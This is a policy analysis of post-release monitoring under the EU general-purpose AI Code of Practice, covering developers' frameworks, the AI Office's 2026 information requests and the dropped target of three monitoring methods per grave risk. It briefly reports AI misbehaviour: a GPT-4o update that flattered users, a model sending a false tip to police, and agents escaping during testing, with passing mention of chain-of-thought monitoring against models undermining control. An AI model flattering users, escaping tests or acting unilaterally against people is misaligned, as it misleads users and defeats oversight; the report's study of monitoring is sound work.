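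The final Code, which did not yet exist at the time, requires a developer to update its Model Report before releasing a deliberate change that materially alters a model's propensities. OpenAI had not recognised that its update did this, so the rule might not have stopped the release. The complaints would then have given OpenAI grounds to update the report, if the flattery undermined its case for accepting a systemic risk.

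### What developers say they do

In an appendix to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu and colleagues compare the published safety frameworks of 11 developers. They rate whether each framework describes a practice explicitly, mentions it only ambiguously or leaves it out. The totals below come from their ratings.

| Practice | Explicit | Ambiguous | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounties | 8 | 2 | 1 |
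| Monitoring of users | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Reporting channels | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Monitoring of outputs | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Incident response | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Red-teaming (simulated attacks on the model) | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Internal escalation and whistleblowing | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Tracing outputs or use downstream | 2 | 0 | 9 |

Only Microsoft and NVIDIA clearly described downstream tracing. Microsoft offers customers tools to monitor the applications they build, and NVIDIA describes watermarks that help identify its models' output. The lack of clear descriptions from other developers is a significant gap, since no developer can see everything its customers' products do. Meta had no practice marked as explicit, and its framework focuses on assessment before release.

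These ratings are based on documents, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that the ratings do not show the full extent of internal practice. Some are also debatable. Magic and NVIDIA get credit for bug bounties, but the descriptions of their policies mention only programmes for reporting vulnerabilities, not payment.

Companies' actions do not always match their ratings either. The comparison found no mention of user monitoring in Anthropic's material, but Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. A blank may therefore mean only that a company left the practice out of its framework. Anthropic has explicit ratings for output monitoring and incident response, but it took two months to detect and report that one of its models had sent a false tip to the police. The incident happened outside ordinary customer use, but it shows that a written policy is weak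 evidence that monitoring works.

The frameworks of the three best-known developers are more specific about watching than about what a finding would change:

- **Google** ties its monitoring to a model's capabilities. If a model's reasoning ability could undermine human control, Google may add automated monitoring of its chain of thought. A test of capability triggers this, so it would not automatically follow from misuse in the logs.
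- **OpenAI** lists usage monitoring that should catch or stop hostile users, and refers to a plan for monitoring and incident response. It gives no operational details of the plan.
- **Anthropic** names an officer who is accountable for interim measures if a model exceeds a safety threshold. Version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, also called for staff to specify beforehand what evidence would show that safeguards were working within the accepted range of risk. The version of February 2026 relies more on regular Risk Reports.

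Of these, Anthropic's earlier requirement comes closest to what the Code's decision process needs. If a company has written down which findings would show that its safeguards are inadequate, outsiders can later ask whether any of them occurred. They would find it much harder to show that a company had broken a general promise to monitor "continuously".

The best evidence of how companies use monitoring would be a decision that it changed. OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update is one example, and the company's account of the evidence shows which signals it had discounted. The Code could produce more examples because every updated Model Report, which the AI Office can read in full, must include a changelog that explains what changed and why. If a signatory's changelogs mention new products and new tests for two years but never a finding from monitoring, the office should ask whether monitoring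 found nothing important or nobody acted on what it found.

### The AI Office's first information requests

The AI Office first used its formal powers to question developers in August 2026, three weeks after it gained them. One set of requests concerned safety and security. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, named four areas of interest:

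- how developers protect their models against theft, whether by people or by AI
- how much access they give outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor a model's use once the public has it

The other set asked about copyright and training data.

The AI Office's first requests for information most likely date from Monday 24 August, the date given in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. A legal briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August, which cannot be right, because Euractiv reported on the 26th that the Commission had used its powers that week. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, cited confirmation from a Commission spokesman on the same day. The mistake may come from Virkkunen's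 LinkedIn post about the requests, which she published on the weekend of Saturday 29 August, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

Reports also differ on how many companies received questions. Early reports mentioned more than 30, and Euractiv gave that number for the copyright questions alone. Virkkunen later said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received the safety questions and about 20 had received the copyright questions (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). So the AI Office probably asked only about 10 developers how they monitor their models. dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and several unnamed Chinese companies among the recipients of information requests.

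The European Commission sent some developers no formal request because it had already been in close contact with them. It describes such technical dialogues as its first tool of choice for checking compliance. The lack of a formal request therefore does not show that the AI Office was satisfied with a company or had no concerns about it.

According to Mätzler, the requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mondaq warns that the Act's fines also apply to developers that fail to respond or give misleading answers. Euractiv describes a more gradual process, in which the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for not responding. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can also run its own evaluation of a model.

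By early December the Commission had announced no findings about how developers monitor models on the market. Its most visible follow-up concerned the summer's break-ins during testing. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details, including whether the incidents had affected organisations in the EU. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

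Any such case may depend on whether the Act applies to testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) noted in October that lawyers disputed the Act's scope. Bloomberg's sources acknowledged the Act's exemptions for research, but said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The first formal proceedings might therefore settle what duties developers have to the public before release without settling how quickly they must act on what they learn afterwards.

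## Should the gravest risks be watched by at least three methods?

In August 2026 the AI Office asked roughly ten developers how they monitor their models, but the final Code gives it no number to check their answers against. An earlier draft proposed counting the methods a developer used to monitor each of its gravest risks, with a target of at least three methods for most of those risks. The drafters dropped the target in March 2025, so it never took effect.

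### The target in the December 2024 draft

Measure 10.12 of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* would have committed developers to monitor systemic risks at their highest risk tier after release. At lower tiers, monitoring was optional. The measure ended with three "potential" key performance indicators, which are figures meant to show whether a developer is keeping a commitment:

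- for 75% of the risks at the highest tiers, the developer collects evidence through at least three forms of monitoring
- for 50% of the risks at lower tiers, it collects evidence through at least one form
- 50% of licensees, the companies with a licence to use the model, report actionable evidence about the highest-tier risks

The drafters called these indicators preliminary and asked for comments. They wanted the Code to be stricter about graver risks and suggested attaching several indicators to a measure as one way to do this. They gave no reason for choosing three methods rather than two or four.

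Because a developer cannot monitor a fraction of a risk, the 75% has to be rounded up.

| Risks at the highest tiers | Risks that need three methods | Risks that may have fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 |

A developer with three top-tier risks would have needed three methods for each. If it split cyber offence into attacks on infrastructure and attacks on businesses, it would have had four risks and could have used fewer than three methods for one of them. The indicator set no rule for how finely to divide risks. It also counted all risks equally, so the developer could have chosen which one to neglect and would have been tempted to choose the one that is hardest to monitor. That might well be biological weapons, for which a single missed case could be catastrophic.

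### What the draft left open

The second draft never defined a "form" of monitoring. Its list of suggested methods included anonymous reporting channels as one item, and "incident report forms and bug bounties" together as another. A developer with an anonymous channel, an incident form and a bounty would have met the target of three if each method counted separately, but not if each list item counted as one form. A developer could also have put the anonymous channel and the incident form on the same web page and counted them as two forms.

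It makes more sense to count bounties and incident forms separately, because bounties are meant to find weaknesses before anyone exploits them, while incident forms record harm afterwards. But the indicator required only that a developer was collecting evidence, no matter how much, so a classifier that screens every conversation would have counted the same as a web form that nobody had filled in for a year.

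The indicator for lower tiers conflicted with the text of the measure. Under the text, developers "may" monitor these risks, but the indicator set a target of monitoring half of them. A developer could therefore have monitored none of them, complied with the text, and still missed the target.

The licensee indicator was the worst of the three. A developer with 40 licensees would have needed 20 of them to report actionable evidence about the gravest risks. But if the model was causing no trouble, honest licensees would have had nothing actionable to report, and the developer would have missed the target. It could have met the target by persuading licensees to describe routine statistics as actionable, or by dropping the ones that reported nothing.

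### How the number disappeared

After receiving 336 submissions on the second draft, the drafters published the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 11 March 2025. It had no indicators, and they told readers not to expect any in the final Code. They explained that the monitoring indicators had been "inflexible and vulnerable to specification gaming". Specification gaming means meeting the letter of a target without achieving its purpose. They removed a target for hours spent on exploratory safety research because it was also vulnerable to gaming. They also worried that the indicators for sharing safety tools might have created perverse incentives. That criticism applies equally to the licensee indicator.

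The number was not the only thing that changed between the drafts and the final *Code of Practice*.

| | Second draft, Measure 10.12 | Third draft, Measure II.4.14 | Final Code, Measure 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of methods | Target of three for most top-tier risks | None, but developers consider "a variety of suitable methods" | None; monitoring must be "appropriate" |
| Lower-tier risks | Optional, with a target of one method for half of them | Best efforts, where needed for forecasting | No separate rule |
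| Licensees | Developers enforce licences that require them to share key evidence | Best efforts to cooperate with them | Not mentioned |
| Breaches of use restrictions | Not mentioned | Developers must collect information | Example only |
| Hidden chains of thought | Not mentioned | Developers of closed models must collect information | Example only |

The third draft listed incident forms and bug bounties separately, which would have settled how to count them, but it no longer required a minimum number of methods. It also made clear that developers could "pick and choose" among suitable methods and did not have to use logging or licences in particular.

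Weakening the rule on licensees may be a bigger loss for monitoring than dropping the minimum of three methods. A developer could meet that minimum by adding a feedback form, without learning anything new. But a licence that requires a software firm to pass on evidence gives the developer information it may not be able to get any other way. Unlike the third draft's monitoring measure, the final measure gives independent evaluators free access to a model, but they can't see what happens inside a customer's product either.

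The third draft was supposed to make up for the missing indicators with sharper reporting duties. Under the final Code, a Model Report must describe the results of the signatory's risk analysis and anything relevant to understanding them, which covers what monitoring has found. But the detailed contents listed in Measures 7.1 to 7.5 do not include the monitoring methods used for each risk, so the AI Office may have to ask for this separately.

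The word "appropriate" gives it some basis for objecting to the answers. According to *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art. If most leading developers combine log analysis, bounties and outside evaluations, a signatory with only a web form will find it hard to call its monitoring appropriate. A required number of methods could also return. The third draft described the Code as a possible bridge to a harmonised EU standard, which could set a minimum. An update to the Code could also set one, though the draft noted that signatories would have to sign the update.

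### What companies and researchers wanted

Companies' main objection to the second draft's monitoring rules was their scope. In the joint *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, several model developers asked for the reference to logging in customers' products to be removed, because developers often cannot see business customers' data. They proposed scanning tools that customers could run themselves, and asked the drafters to clarify that the Code created no general duty to monitor.

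Another industry paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, called for indicators based on outcomes. It argued that, for monitoring, receiving, investigating and acting on reports from the companies that build and run products "would suffice". That amounts to a single, passive method, which would miss any misuse that those companies failed to notice or preferred not to report.

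Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, was more sympathetic to the draft but wanted some indicators scrapped. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, he singled out a target that tied the engineering hours spent on testing for the gravest risks to 75% of those spent on a company's largest non-safety project. That project, he noted, might involve hundreds of people. He also warned against regulation becoming a "box-ticking exercise" that irritates staff without making models safer.

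None of these three papers discusses the three-method target. They are evidence of resistance to indicators in general, but they do not show that this target was unworkable.

Removing the indicators did not satisfy the Code's industry critics. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, another company paper, said that some provisions would still use up limited risk-management resources. In July 2025 the trade association CCIA Europe (2025) called even the final Code a disproportionate burden. By contrast, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a civil society group that took part in the drafting, objected that the third draft's requirements had moved further from the spirit of the AI Act, though its complaint was about transparency and fundamental rights rather than the number of monitoring methods.

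### What a second and third method add

The usual argument for using several methods is that one will catch what another misses. This works less well when the methods miss the same cases.

Suppose each of three methods catches 40% of harmful cases. If they are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by another no more or less likely, the chance that all three miss a case is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so together they catch about 78%. If all three catch exactly the same cases, they still catch only 40%, and the second and third methods add cost without catching any more cases.

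Real methods probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose half of all harmful cases leave visible traces, and each method catches 80% of those cases and none of the others. Each method again catches 40% overall.

| Number of methods | Independent | Half the cases hidden from all | All catch the same cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 48% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 50% | 40% |
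| 4 | 87% | 50% | 40% |

In the middle column, three methods catch about half of all cases, because the other half is hidden from them. They catch nearly all the visible cases, so the developer might reasonably think that its monitoring works very well. Adding more methods of the same sort, even up to ten, would not raise the total above 50%. To go higher, the developer needs a method that can detect hidden cases, even a fairly poor one. A fourth method that caught just 30% of them would raise the total from 50% to about 65%.

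Even when the methods are independent, each one adds less than the one before, with no jump at the third. If each catches 40% of cases, the second adds 24 percentage points, the third 14 and the fourth 9. The quality of the methods matters at least as much as their number. Three independent methods that each catch 10% of cases together catch 27%, compared with 80% for a single strong method. Yet a developer using the three weak methods would meet the draft's target for that risk, while one using only the strong method would miss it.

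OpenAI's GPT-4o update passed offline tests and received favourable ratings from trial users, but neither method detected that it was too flattering. A third set of favourable ratings would have made OpenAI more confident in the update without helping it detect the problem.

### Estimating what two methods have missed

A developer that uses at least two methods can estimate how much both have missed. Ecologists use the same idea to count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

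Suppose incident reports reveal 40 flaws in a model's safeguards and a bug bounty reveals 30, of which 12 are on both lists. The bounty found 12 of the 40 reported flaws, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all flaws, its 30 finds imply a total of 100:

estimated total = (found by reports × found by bounty) / found by both = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

The two methods have found 58 different flaws (40 + 30 − 12), so an estimated 42 remain undiscovered. This estimate is much more useful to the AI Office than a statement that the developer uses two methods, because it gives some idea of how many flaws the developer has yet to find.

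The estimate is rough. An overlap of 8 flaws would have given a total of 150, and an overlap of 16 would have given 75. A standard margin-of-error formula gives a range of about 65 to 130.

Shared blind spots are a bigger problem because they make the estimate too low. Suppose another 50 flaws appear only in languages that neither the bounty hunters nor the people filing reports use. Neither list changes, so the formula still gives 100, but the true total is 150. The same happens to a lesser degree if both methods tend to find the easy flaws. Those flaws appear on both lists, and the large overlap leads the developer to underestimate how many difficult ones are left.

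Some bounty rules can instead inflate the estimate. Hunters get nothing for a flaw the developer already knows about, so they have little reason to report one they recognise as known. If they held back 9 of the 12 shared flaws, the bounty's total would fall to 21 and the overlap to 3, and the formula would give 280 flaws (40 × 21 / 3). The estimate would also be misleading if the developer fixed the 40 reported flaws before the bounty began, because hunters could no longer find them. The developer should apply both methods to the same version of the model and record duplicates before rejecting them.

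A third method allows a partial check on the result. Suppose log analysis finds 50 flaws, of which 20 are also among the 40 in the incident reports and 5 are among the 30 found by the bounty. Comparing the logs with the reports gives an estimated total of 100 (40 × 50 / 20), but comparing the logs with the bounty gives 300 (30 × 50 / 5). If all three methods were independent, the estimates should roughly agree. The gap is a sign that some of the methods overlap more or less than they would by chance, so the developer should not trust the first figure of 100. This is a better reason for choosing three methods over two than any the drafters gave, though comparing the lists cannot reveal a flaw that none of the three methods can find.

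### Why a minimum number still has some appeal

An official can check a three-method minimum in an afternoon by asking a developer to name the methods for each grave risk and show that they are running. Judging whether a monitoring programme is "appropriate" takes an expert much longer, and the AI Office's safety team has 38 people to cover all the signatories.

A minimum number of methods is also hard to evade entirely. A developer that only reads reports from business customers would have to set up two more methods to reach three. These may be cheap, but they give people a way to send warnings that would otherwise not have arrived. The industry paper's proposal to rely on customer reports alone suggests that some companies would do very little if left to choose.

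A minimum protects against sudden failures too. A developer that relied only on reading its model's reasoning could lose most of its monitoring without noticing if it made a training mistake like Google's. Running two other methods would give it some chance of finding out. A fixed minimum also makes it harder for managers to cut a method that has found nothing for a year, since a useful method for a rare risk may find nothing for that long.

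Cost is a weak objection for the largest companies. Brundage estimated that a big company already taking reasonable precautions would need at most one more programme manager, one lawyer and one engineer to comply with all the second draft's rules on systemic risk, apart from the targets for engineering hours. He also suggested that companies share the infrastructure for bounties and anonymous reporting channels. This would save money, but a fault in a shared reporting system could cut off reports to several developers at once.

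### Where a count fails

The strongest reason for dropping the target is that developers could meet it with methods that are useless for the risk. Suppose two developers both worry that somebody will use their model to make a biological weapon. One has a feedback button, an incident form and a person who searches public forums. The other has a classifier that screens all its traffic, a bounty for biology jailbreaks and outside experts who test the model without its safeguards. Both meet the target, but a careful group working in secret will not report itself or post its plans on a forum, so the first developer would probably learn nothing until people fell ill.

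Requiring three methods can even make monitoring worse if it draws staff away from a good one. Every channel needs people to read what comes in, and AI-written reports have already overwhelmed some software bug bounties. A developer with four safety staff might do better to put them all on one well-designed detector than to spread them across three channels they don't have time to read properly.

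The target suited open-weight models poorly, even though their developers could have met it. The second draft suggested logging only for closed models that customers reach through an API, but it encouraged every developer to consider reporting channels, bounties and searches of public forums. A developer of an open-weight model could have met the target with those three methods and still known almost nothing about what people did with private copies. A developer of a closed model could also have met it with those three while ignoring its own logs, which were its best evidence.

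Model developers argued in a joint paper that monitoring a model after its retirement is especially difficult when it is open source. That is true, but it does not justify less scrutiny of such models overall. Brundage criticised the draft for expecting less red-teaming from developers of open models, even though a company that offers a model through an API has more ways to stop harm after release. If a developer will be unable to see or stop misuse later, the sensible response is to require more testing before release rather than lower the target for monitoring, which would only reduce what anyone knows about the model.

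### Better rules than a count

Requiring different kinds of methods would fix the worst problem, and the kinds should be defined by what makes a method fail. Log analysis and monitoring of hidden reasoning fail when the developer cannot see the data. Feedback and incident forms fail when nobody notices or reports the harm. Bounties and outside evaluations fail when the testers lack the skill or access they need. Searches for malware and forum posts fail when misuse leaves no public trace. A rule could require at least two methods that fail for different reasons, and an explanation of how each could detect the particular risk. The developer in the biology example could not have justified its feedback button under such a rule.

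Another option is to measure how much a method detects. An outside evaluator could plant 100 dangerous requests in a developer's traffic and count how many the developer's monitoring flags. If it flags 80, the estimated detection rate is 80%, give or take about eight percentage points. The AI Office could test an incident form in a similar way by submitting realistic test reports and timing how long it is before someone competent reads them.

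A detection rate is closer to what a regulator wants to know, but developers can game it too. A detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%, so the developer would also have to report false alarms. A developer that writes its own test requests may make them too easy. Nobody can plant a realistic case of slow manipulation across a whole population, or send test requests to a stranger's private copy of an open-weight model.

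| Rule | What the AI Office would check | How a developer could comply and learn little | Fit with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three methods | The number of methods in use | Choose three cheap methods with the same blind spot | Easy to meet, but reveals little about private use |
| Methods that fail for different reasons | Why each method could detect the risk | Exaggerate the differences | Possible, with fewer kinds to choose from |
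| A minimum detection rate | The share of planted cases found, and false alarms | Use easy test cases | Works only where a company runs the model |
| "Appropriate" monitoring, as in the final Code | The developer's overall reasoning | Describe its methods in general terms | Flexible, but leaves most to judgement |

The best rule would probably combine the second and third of these. For every risk at the highest tier, rather than 75% of them, a developer would use at least two methods that fail for different reasons, and publish a detection rate wherever an outsider can test one. A developer that thought one method was enough could explain why in its Model Report, but it would have to show how it would find out if that method stopped working. This exception would address much of the drafters' worry about inflexibility.

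The AI Office could try much of this without changing the Code, because it can already ask developers for information. For each top-tier risk, it could ask which methods a signatory uses, what would make each one fail, when each last found something, and how many of each method's findings were also found by another. The office could use the last answer to attempt the overlap estimate itself. A signatory that has never compared its methods' findings could not answer that question, and would not know whether its second and third methods add anything.
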